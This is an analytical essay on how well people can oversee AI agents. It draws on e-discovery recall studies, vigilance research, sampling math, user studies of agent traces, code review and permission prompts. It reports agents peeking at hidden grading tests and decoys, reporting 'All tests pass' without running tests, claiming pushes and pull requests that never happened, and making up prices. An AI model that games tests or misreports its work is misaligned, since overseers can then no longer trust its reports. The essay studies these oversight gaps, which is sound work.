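Even a reader who finds the right passage may not see what is wrong with it. Destefanis and Aste gave teams of agents an eight-step invoicing task. Teams of two and teams of four each succeeded in nine of ten runs, but teams of eight failed all ten because of rounding. The instructions were to pass on the unrounded tax figure and to round once at the end. In the smaller teams one agent had both instructions, but in the teams of eight the agent that calculated tax had the first and the agent that formatted the invoices had the second. The teams of eight discussed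 rounding in every run but never settled it. A reviewer who searched the transcripts for "round" would have found the discussion, but would have needed both agents' instructions to see why the result was wrong.

Some misconduct is easier to detect because software can count it without anyone reading the agents' messages. The researchers graded each run with hidden tests that no prompt told the agents to look for. After the main runs, they checked the log of file reads and found that agents had opened the tests in 234 of those runs. They then repeated part of the experiment with decoys in place of the tests, and an agent opened the decoy in 80 per cent of 244 runs.

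### Thirty thousand agents at once

AI companies now run far more agents than any of these experiments used. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni's Reuters report on figures the company published the next month. That many agents could form 450 million pairs. Most of those pairs presumably never exchange a message, so the amount of text each agent writes is a better guide to how much people would have to read.

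Suppose, for illustration, that each agent writes 20 tokens a second without stopping. Together they would produce 600,000 tokens a second, or 2.16 billion an hour. If each person reads 19,000 tokens an hour, about 113,000 people would have to read without pause to keep up, nearly four for every agent. If they worked 40 hours a week, the company would need about 475,000 readers.

The assumed rate may well be too high, since agents spend part of their time waiting for tools. Soni also reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about one per agent every 80 seconds. At 20 tokens a second, an agent would write 1,600 tokens for each decision, which seems a lot for routine work. If the agents wrote a tenth as much, 11,000 people would still have to read around the clock. Neither estimate includes the output of the agents' tools.

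Anthropic instead has software check every action before the agent carries it out. The software blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 decisions over the month. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If those 50 transcripts were as long as the MAST records, reading them in full would take about 390 hours, or a working week for ten people. If each agent wrote 20 tokens a second, those ten people would read about one in every 48,000 tokens the agents wrote.

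## How well lawyers find relevant documents in large archives

If people read only one in every 48,000 tokens that a company's agents write, the company needs a way to estimate what they miss. Lawyers have faced the same problem with documents for decades. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, a process known as discovery. An archive may hold millions of emails, and a court can penalise a party that leaves out too many relevant ones. Researchers have therefore measured how much of the relevant material lawyers find, both when they search an archive and when they read all of it.

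### Searching by keyword

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM search program, on the archive for a large corporate lawsuit. According to *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), San Francisco was suing the contractors that had built the region's BART rail system, and $237 million was at stake. The archive held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The documents averaged 10,000 characters, so one person would need about 4,700 hours to read them all.

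The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals turned each request into search queries and sent the lawyers copies of what they found. The lawyers graded every document and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75 per cent of the relevant documents, the minimum they considered essential to the defence.

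To calculate recall, the researchers had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2 per cent of the archive was relevant, so a random sample of manageable size would have contained very few relevant documents. The researchers instead sampled where missed documents were likely to be. If a query required the terms A, B, C and D, they looked at documents that contained A, B and C but not D, and did the same for every other combination with at least one term present and one missing. A query with n terms has 2ⁿ − 2 such combinations, or 14 for four terms. The lawyers graded the sampled documents without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them. The method leaves out relevant documents elsewhere in the archive, so it gives a maximum for recall.

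Across the 40 requests used for the calculation, the lawyers found an average of 20.0 per cent of the relevant documents, with a range of 2.8 to 78.7 per cent. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, puts the average at less than 20 per cent, which is reasonable because the 20.0 per cent figure is a maximum estimate. The lawyers believed they had passed a threshold of 75 per cent.

The lawyers had little reason to suspect a problem. On average, 79 per cent of the documents they saw were relevant, and they couldn't see the ones the search had missed. Blair calls this misplaced confidence the "fallacy of abundance", a term he takes from Don Swanson. The city made a similar mistake. Blair reports that it settled partly because the company had convinced it that the defence had better control of the documents.

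Most of the missed documents used different words from the ones the lawyers searched for. The lawyers searched for "accident", but people involved in it wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For one request, the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that retrieved relevant documents. A device that some authors called "trap correction" appeared elsewhere as the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". The researchers spent a full working week tracing those names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

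Searchers also miss relevant documents when they add terms to shorten a list of results. In an example from Blair and Maron, a searcher has a 60 per cent chance of thinking of one useful word, and 70 per cent of the relevant documents contain it. For a second word, the figures are 50 and 60 per cent. If these chances are independent, the chance that the searcher thinks of both words and a given relevant document contains both is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent.

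In the formula recall = c × a × d, the weak factor here was a, the share of relevant material that reached a reader. The lawyers themselves decided which documents counted as relevant, and they graded consistently when the researchers sent them the same documents again.

Salton (1986), a leading researcher on text search, disputed Blair and Maron's conclusion, arguing that the searchers could have found more relevant documents by broadening their queries and accepting more irrelevant results. Some of the study's examples support him. Blair and Maron call a set of 420 documents unreasonably large, but a reviewer could probably read it in a few days, a small cost in a $237 million lawsuit. Broader searches would have been less practical where a single word returned more than 10,000 documents.

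### Reading everything

Lawyers can avoid the vocabulary problem by reading every document, but this is expensive and still misses much of the relevant material. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, studied a review carried out for the US Justice Department when the telephone company Verizon bought its rival MCI. Verizon's team of 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million documents in about four months for $13.6 million, or $8.50 each. In a separate 2008 test, volunteers, most of them law students, reviewed 21.5 documents an hour. At that rate, 1.6 million would take about 74,000 hours.

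About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each judged the same random sample of 5,000 documents from the Verizon archive. Team A agreed with the original lawyers on 76 per cent of them and Team B on 72 per cent. Agreement was this high only because most documents were irrelevant. A reviewer who marked every document irrelevant would have agreed with the original lawyers 90 per cent of the time. Of the 488 documents that the original lawyers had marked relevant, Team A marked 238 as relevant and Team B 263. Cohen's kappa between the two teams was 0.24, compared with 0.88 among the annotators who labelled agent failures for MAST.

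Roitblat and colleagues also had two companies classify the archive with software, and compared the results with the original lawyers' decisions. The software found about as many relevant documents as the human teams and marked fewer irrelevant documents as relevant. But this comparison treats the original review as correct, which is doubtful. When Teams A and B disagreed, Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer and co-author of the study, decided between them. If his decisions and the teams' shared judgements are correct, the sample contained 955 relevant documents and the original lawyers found 216 of them, or 23 per cent. That is close to the recall of the keyword searches in the BART case. The lawyers' true recall may be higher, since the later teams seem to have interpreted relevance more broadly.

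*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) had a better standard of comparison. It used results from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference, a US government-sponsored test of search methods in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. For each request, law students and professional reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents. The teams could appeal against those judgements to a senior lawyer, whose decision was final.

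One of the teams, from the University of Waterloo, first searched the archive interactively and read about 12,500 documents at 22 seconds each. It used those decisions to train a program that ranked the remaining documents by how likely they were to be relevant. The team then read down the ranking at about 3 seconds per document and used its new decisions to keep improving the program. The whole process took about 30 hours per request. Reading the entire archive at 21.5 documents an hour would take about 39,000 hours.

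| Review | Standard of comparison | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, Team A | Original lawyers | 49% | 20% |
| Verizon, Team B | Original lawyers | 54% | 18% |
| Verizon, first software system | Original lawyers | 46% | 27% |
| Verizon, second software system | Original lawyers | 53% | 29% |
| Verizon, Team A | Later reviewers and senior lawyer | 77% | 61% |
| Verizon, Team B | Later reviewers and senior lawyer | 84% | 55% |
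| Enron, people reading everything (estimated) | Reviewers, corrected on appeal | 59% | 32% |
| Enron, people assisted by software | Reviewers, corrected on appeal | 77% | 85% |

The Enron figures are averages over five requests. The difference in precision is statistically significant, but the difference in recall is not. Recall for the people who read everything ranged from 25 to 80 per cent across requests.

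When relevant documents are very rare, even careful reviewers mark mostly irrelevant ones, so the reviewers' low precision makes them seem less accurate than they were. For one request, about financial deals called prepay transactions, precision was only 5 per cent. The published figures imply that about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents were relevant to this request, and that the reviewers would have found about 1,900 of them. They would also have wrongly marked about 36,000 irrelevant documents, or about 4 per cent of all the irrelevant ones.

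The reviewers missed some obviously relevant messages. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant messages that professional reviewers had marked irrelevant for two of the requests. They judged that 65 per cent of these markings were plain errors, 31 per cent came from misreading the instructions and only 4 per cent were debatable. One request was for anything about destroying documents, and a reviewer rejected a message whose sender said he would be shredding until 11 a.m. So d can be well below 1 even when the sign is a single word in a very short email.

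The comparison has several weaknesses. Cormack worked on the Waterloo entry, and the article covers only two of the eleven teams, chosen because they were the most likely to beat manual review. The appeals also favoured the competing teams. Teams had no reason to challenge a judgement that agreed with their own, so a successful appeal could only lower the reviewers' score. The results show that reading a small, well-chosen share of the documents can match or beat reading everything, but not that most software achieves this. Both the Verizon and Enron tests also predate large language models, so their software figures are a poor guide to how well a current monitor would do, though the limits of human readers have presumably changed much less.

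### Long watches and rare targets

Psychologists have studied two reasons why people overlook things in plain view: they tire during long watches, and they expect to find nothing.

Norman Mackworth published the classic experiment on keeping watch for long periods in 1948, after wartime radar operators had missed signals. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, once a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

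These percentages don't apply directly to reading, because a reader sets the pace and can reread a line, while Mackworth's volunteers had an instant to catch each signal and couldn't look back. Someone who approves an agent's steps as they scroll past is more like the volunteers. Roitblat and colleagues think fatigue and inattention almost certainly affected the Verizon review, which ran 16 hours a day, seven days a week. That is plausible, but nobody can tell from the missed documents whether the reviewers were tired, misunderstood the text or pressed the wrong key.

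Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people are more likely to miss an object when it rarely appears. Their volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything learn to stop searching each image sooner.

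A reader also decides when to stop looking, so the effect probably applies to text, though its size there is unknown. OrcaTec (2011), Roitblat's company, argues that the proportion of relevant documents in a collection influences how reviewers judge each document. Grossman and Cormack suspect that their own test overstated how well the human reviewers did, because the samples contained a higher share of relevant documents than the full archive, but neither they nor OrcaTec measured the effect.

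Bad items could easily be much rarer in an archive of agents' messages than in Wolfe's rarest condition. Seven bad messages in 70,000, for example, is one in 10,000. Using a model monitor to choose what people read should help, because more of the transcripts they open will contain real problems. Planting known errors to measure d also makes problems more common. If an auditor plants errors in one transcript out of five, reviewers may catch a larger share of them than they would of real problems at their natural rate, which would make the measured d too high.

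### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose someone reads 300 messages chosen at random from an archive of 70,000, about the size of the one METR had to investigate, and finds nothing wrong. If a fraction p of the archive is bad, the probability that all 300 are clean is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The reader can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that no more than about 700 messages are bad. When a sample of n items contains no bad ones, the upper limit on the share of bad items in the archive is roughly 3/n. This limit barely depends on the archive's size, so if a sample of 300 from 7 million messages were clean, up to 1 per cent of the messages, or 70,000, could still be bad.

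A sample large enough to catch a handful of bad messages has to cover much of the archive. If the reader covers a share s and the archive contains k bad messages, the probability of meeting at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Setting P to 95 per cent and k to 7 gives s = 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35 per cent.

| Bad messages among 70,000 | Share to read for a 95% chance of meeting one | Messages to read |
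|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.4% | 300 |
| 70 | 4.2% | 2,900 |
| 7 | 35% | 24,400 |
| 1 | 95% | 66,500 |

Messages in Destefanis and Aste's eight-agent teams average about 150 tokens. At that length, 300 messages take less than two and a half hours to read, and 24,400 take nearly 200 hours. Someone who reads all 24,400 is likely to find at least one of the seven relevant messages, but would have to read more than 99 per cent of the archive to have a 95 per cent chance of finding all seven.

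These calculations assume that the reader recognises every bad message they see. If they recognise only half and find none in a sample of 300, the archive could still contain up to about 1,400 bad messages instead of 700. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of seven bad messages, they would need to read about 70 per cent of the archive.

Random sampling can therefore show that a problem isn't common, but it is a poor way to find a rare one. Reviewers can also use it to check a search or a monitor, by randomly sampling what it did not flag and estimating how much it missed. This would have warned the lawyers in the BART case if the sample had included enough of the documents their search missed.

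### How transcripts differ from legal documents

The vocabulary problem may be milder in transcripts. Hundreds of engineers and managers wrote the BART documents over several years, with their own slang and spelling mistakes, while copies of one model probably describe the same thing in more similar words. But an auditor often doesn't know what kind of misconduct to look for, whereas a lawyer starts with a request about a known subject. Searching for "assume" worked in the chair order because there were only three transcripts. Across thousands, it would return mostly harmless assumptions. The BART archive also suggests that the most important passages could be the hardest to find by keyword, because the people who might have been to blame for the accident used euphemisms for it.

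Transcripts are also much longer than emails and other documents. The average BART document was about 2,200 tokens, which takes seven minutes to read, and the Waterloo team judged many emails in 3 seconds each. A typical MAST record takes about eight hours to read. Reviewers who give a single verdict on a record that long are more likely to miss the one line that matters, so error rates are probably higher for whole transcripts than for emails.

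The comparison is weakest when a reader needs context. A lawyer can usually tell from an email alone whether it is about shredding or football, but an auditor often has to decide whether a statement is true. An auditor could not spot the guessed delivery charge in the chair order or the rounding error in the invoicing task from a single message. A random sample of 300 single messages could include both kinds of failure and still look clean. The 1 per cent limit covers only problems that a reader can recognise from one message. To check for others, an auditor has to sample whole exchanges, along with the reasoning and tool outputs behind them.

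## How well people check one agent's trace: three Microsoft studies

Someone who uses a single agent has an easier job than a lawyer with a large archive, because they have only one trace to check, know what they asked for, and can often look up the answer themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people in this position, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. Even when their only job was to decide whether the agent's answer was right, participants accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

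### Three errands at once

Magentic-UI, the agent in all three studies, shows a written log of its plan and actions next to a live view of its browser, and keeps screenshots that users can revisit. The researchers first watched people run three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, and calculate how much a family of four would save over four visits by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

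Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, people working with the agent got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium task in 10 of 12.

In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three items when the cart held two. Opening the cart to check would have taken a few seconds. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetiser section, although the heading was visible. An omission like this is hard to find in a log of actions, because the log records only what the agent did.

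The aquarium failures resemble the one in the chair order. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

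These failure rates depend on how often the agent made errors as well as how well people detected them, and the researchers chose tasks on which the agent sometimes made mistakes. Participants also partly decided what counted as an error. One noticed that only five of the six tuna recipes were there but thought five was probably good enough. The study does show how people check when nobody tells them to. Many looked mainly at the final answer, and some opened the trace only if something seemed off. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

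### Three shorter displays

Participants found the log verbose and repetitive, so the researchers designed three ways to shorten it. The Flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation display is a short text that justifies the answer, with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots. The Specification lists the requirements a correct answer must meet, with a tick beside each one the agent met. It also lists the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum passes doesn't want to bring guests, and mostly leaves out the order of events.

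Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, then judged finished runs as correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. Each display came with three tasks, two of which the agent had got wrong, and participants could still consult the full log.

| Display | Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | Correct verdicts when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
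| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Each display had its own tasks, so the Specification may have had easier ones. People also spent longer on it and consulted the full log eight times, compared with four times for the Flowchart and twice for the Citation display. Some of its advantage may come from this extra reading.

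On average, participants liked the Specification best and the original Magentic-UI interface least. But when the researchers asked eight participants which would best help them check an answer, the original interface came first because of its detail.

The researchers made the displays by hand, based on the agent's log. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick. A display built this way can't reveal an error when the log itself is wrong, as with the item missing from the cart.

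### Faster, surer and about as accurate

For the last study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full log and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task. They said whether the result was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

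The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that seconds and confidence ratings are on the same scale:

g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

M₁ is the average with the new display, M₀ the average with the old one, and s the standard deviation within the two groups. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate such differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When people caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds and J about 0.97, so g is 0.97 × (230 − 271) / 62, or about −0.65.

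| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time taken, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The counts can be worked out from the published averages. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the old display and the same number with the new one. They accepted 22 of the 24 right answers with the old display and all 24 with the new one, which accounts for the entire small gain in accuracy.

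The new display also made people's confidence less informative. With the old display, people who accepted an answer gave an average confidence of 5.0 when it was right and 3.6 when it was wrong. With the new one, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. Rechecking every low-confidence approval would have caught some errors under the old display, but probably few under the new one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed, since they are easy to see and some were wrong.

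Twelve people are too few to establish most of these differences. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. Both also appear to be calculated as if every verdict were independent, although each participant gave several, so the real uncertainty is larger. Participants gave 37 correct verdicts out of 48 with the new display and 35 out of 48 without it, so its true effect on accuracy could be from about 13 percentage points worse to 21 points better.

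Small studies are better at discovering common problems than at comparing designs. If a difficulty affects a quarter of all users, the chance that at least one of 12 participants has it is 1 − 0.75¹², or 97 per cent. The finding that people miss errors in traces is therefore much more reliable than any ranking of the displays. People probably miss a larger share of errors in everyday use than these participants did, because half of the answers in the study were wrong and people overlook errors more often when errors are rare. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which defeats the purpose of having an agent.

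### Detail hides errors and so do outlines

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and it usually was. Agents tend to choose sensible steps and then make a mistake carrying one out. An outline of the chair order would read "find suppliers, compare prices, check the total, recommend one", which is what a careful buyer would do. But within those steps, the agent guessed the delivery charge and skipped a check.

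A log that includes the faulty steps must also include hundreds of similar lines that turn out not to matter, because nobody knows in advance which step will go wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that a full list of actions overwhelms people, while a summary of the process hides errors and reassures them. Removing the process doesn't solve the problem either. Participants who used the Specification complained that they couldn't follow how the agent had reached its answer.

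The list of assumptions seems the most promising solution, because it shows where the agent made a choice the user might not have made. Participants praised it, and two used it to find errors. But the researchers wrote the lists themselves. In a real product, a model would have to write them, and it could leave out the assumption that matters, as agents' summaries often do.

People have similar trouble checking a single model's chain of thought. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a chain of thought that contained errors and asked what made it hard to check. The users found it too long and repetitive, and several wanted a summary. They also lost track of the argument when the model backtracked or corrected itself, because they could no longer tell which earlier statements a conclusion depended on. Some had to search the web to check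 facts.

The researchers then built ReasonDiag, an interface that shows the chain as a diagram. A model splits the text into sentences and identifies the earlier sentences each one depends on. The software checks factual claims against web searches and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. It marks suspected errors in red and puts a red outline around later steps that rely on them.

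This lets a user start at the answer and read backwards. A mathematics student checking a 97-step chain followed the red lines from the final answer to a subtraction in which the model had failed to borrow from the thousands digit. Another user examined a question about a baseball player's 1977 season. The model had first given a statistic with the words "but I'm not sure", then repeated it as fact without looking anything up. The searcher's guess in the chair order was likewise later treated as a confirmed price.

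Sixteen users gave ReasonDiag an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors. The ratings are weak evidence, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how many errors people found or compare them with people who read plain text. Participants in the Microsoft studies felt more confident without catching more errors. In a separate test on 13 chains, ReasonDiag's error detector had an average recall of 80 per cent and an average precision of 31 per cent. Users would have to dismiss about two false alarms for every real error it flagged, and anyone who read only the flagged steps would miss about a fifth of the errors. Nearly half of the false alarms occurred because the detector misjudged an early step and then flagged the steps that depended on it.

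### Code review when the volume triples

People who check agents' work professionally face a growing queue as well as long traces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company, who submitted 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The engineers met the goal in ten months, by which time the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI.

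Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent. About half were approved without comment throughout the period. Automated reviewers covered 84 per cent by the end, up from about 19 per cent.

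People didn't review less in total. If 21 per cent of a volume 3.1 times as large received comments, the number of pull requests with comments rose by about two thirds. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, and approved twice as many as before without comment. In the formula for inspection share, the number of readers n rose by half and the amount of text T tripled, while each reader did the same amount of careful work. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the share of code that received comments may have fallen further.

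The loss of review had no visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught little, although He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and any long-term damage to the code. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it. AI-written code drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other code by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, so reviewers did not single it out for lighter treatment.

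Evidence from other companies is consistent with this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in data from 224 organisations, human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, whether or not AI wrote it. In a survey of 239 reviewers for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78 per cent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. All these figures concern the finished code. They don't measure how often anyone reads the agents' transcripts, which are usually much longer.

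### Approving commands without reading them

Permission prompts should be easier to check than traces or pull requests, because each is often a single command. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate could be sensible if 97 per cent of the commands are harmless.

Anthropic tested whether people read the prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew the company was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

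The experiment is a large-scale version of the planted-error test that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The dangerous command was on the screen, so *a*, the share of warning signs that reached the reader, was 1. Recall was low because *d*, the share that the reader recognised and acted on, was about 0.14, and shortening the text would hardly raise *d*.

The figure may be too low for ordinary users, because the testers worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage their own files, and because Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with its own automated check. But many real users bypass prompts. Half of those who use Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

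Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In the summary by Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to rely too much on the system, interpret its output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what it does. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July, described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The date for systems built into other products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The Microsoft studies suggest that giving overseers these powers won't be enough. People working on the aquarium task could edit the plan, take over the browser and reject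 the answer, but most didn't notice that they needed to.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem will grow because using agents erodes the abilities that oversight depends on. To catch an agent's mistake, a person needs attention, scepticism and knowledge of the work, which people maintain by doing the work themselves. An agent takes over most of it and leaves them to approve long runs of actions that are nearly always fine. When a serious error comes, they are out of practice and barely paying attention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system can do, the less prepared its operators are for the cases it can't handle.

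They add that training could make this worse. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, they will reward agents for whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Their proposed remedies include having overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's, rotating them between tasks, and requiring them to regularly do the work without AI.

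The drop from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers fits this argument, but it happened within a single session and a break might reverse it. The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted could reflect a lack of time. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes mainly from studies of other uses of AI and from users' own accounts. One of these studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that programmers get worse at spotting dangerous commands.

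They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they argue, while an agent acts, and the user has to follow a many-step plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

Anthropic's data suggest that using agents has not weakened users' judgement. Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may ignore the prompts because there are too many of them and almost all are safe. In that case, asking fewer and more important questions, as Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, could restore much of the oversight.

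But users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they found a mistake. A plan is also only an outline, so it can look fine and still go wrong when the agent carries it out. No plan for the aquarium task would have mentioned that the agent was going to make up the youth price. A better test would be to plant errors in the work that the same overseers check over many months, with a steady workload and regular breaks, and see whether they catch fewer over time.

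## What agents' reports leave out of their own work

Many users rely on an agent's final message instead of the trace. The agent writes that message, so users learn about the work from the system they are supposed to be checking. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these messages with logs of what the agents had done.

The data come from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. Claude Code accounts for 83 per cent of the sessions. A session can leave three records. The plan is what the agent writes that it will do, the log lists the agent's tool calls (about 59 in a typical session), and the report is the agent's last message to the user. The software that runs the agent records the log automatically, so the agent does not control its wording.

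The researchers sorted the actions in the logs into six types: reading, writing, running commands, fetching material from the network, managing tasks or other agents, and everything else. A Claude model then split the reports into about 20,600 claims. Roughly 63 per cent of these described an action, 32 per cent an outcome such as "the bug is fixed", and 5 per cent something the agent had not done. If a claim named a file or command, a simple rule matched it to the first log entry containing that name. A model judged most of the others. Omission is the share of the log that no claim refers to:

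omission = 1 − (actions matched to a claim) / (all actions in the log)

The average over 5,115 sessions was 90.6 per cent, so a report referred to about one action in eleven.

Much of this follows from the length of the reports. The median report makes four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. A report with four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7 per cent, even if one claim describes several actions, such as "I updated the imports in twelve files". The researchers also used only the last message of each session. Agents averaged about seven text responses per session, and some of the earlier ones may have described earlier work.

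The researchers also gave a model each report on its own and asked it to list the actions the report implied. They scored the list against the log with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average F1 score was 0.20 and the median was 0.14. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log. But if a report let the reader list only four of 59 actions, all correctly, precision would be 1, recall would be 4/59 and F1 would be 0.13. A short, perfectly accurate report would therefore score about the same as the typical report.

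An incomplete report is only a weak sign that the agent's work went badly. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or deleted the agent's code than in other sessions.

### From the log to "All tests pass"

False claims in a report are more serious than omitted actions. One agent wrote "All tests pass" in its report. The log for that session lists twelve actions, all of them either file reads or text searches through the test files. The agent never ran the tests, so it could not have known whether they passed.

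A developer who read only the report would have no reason to doubt the claim, and reading the changed code would not settle it. The developer could find the problem in seconds by searching the log for a test command, but only if they thought to do so. In two similar cases, one agent reported pushing changes to a remote server when its log contained no push, and another reported creating a pull request when it had only inspected an automated build and read some configuration files.

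The study doesn't establish how common such claims are. The researchers had a model check claims against the logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found support for 66 of those claims, while the human coder found support for only 36. They disagreed on 44 claims, 37 of which the model accepted and the human rejected. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.19, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A user who asks another model to verify an agent's report could get similarly lenient answers.

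### Reports that follow the abandoned plan

Agents abandoned an average of 28 per cent of their planned steps. This is often sensible, since an agent learns more about a task as it works. But the report can mislead an auditor if it describes the planned steps rather than the ones the agent took.

To test for this, the researchers wrote the plan P, the log L and the report R as sequences of action types. LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both sequences, with gaps allowed. They measured how far the agent departed from its plan, and whether the report was closer to the plan than to the log:

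divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests (read, write, run). Its log shows that it read two files, edited one and stopped (read, read, write), but it reports that it "updated the handler and ran the tests" (write, run). Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in order, so divergence is 1/3. All of the reported actions are in the plan and half are in the log, so drift is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5.

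In 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero. Reports tended to be closer to the log when the agent had followed its plan and closer to the plan when it had not. Divergence and drift correlated at 0.55, and adjusting for sequence length barely changed the relationship.

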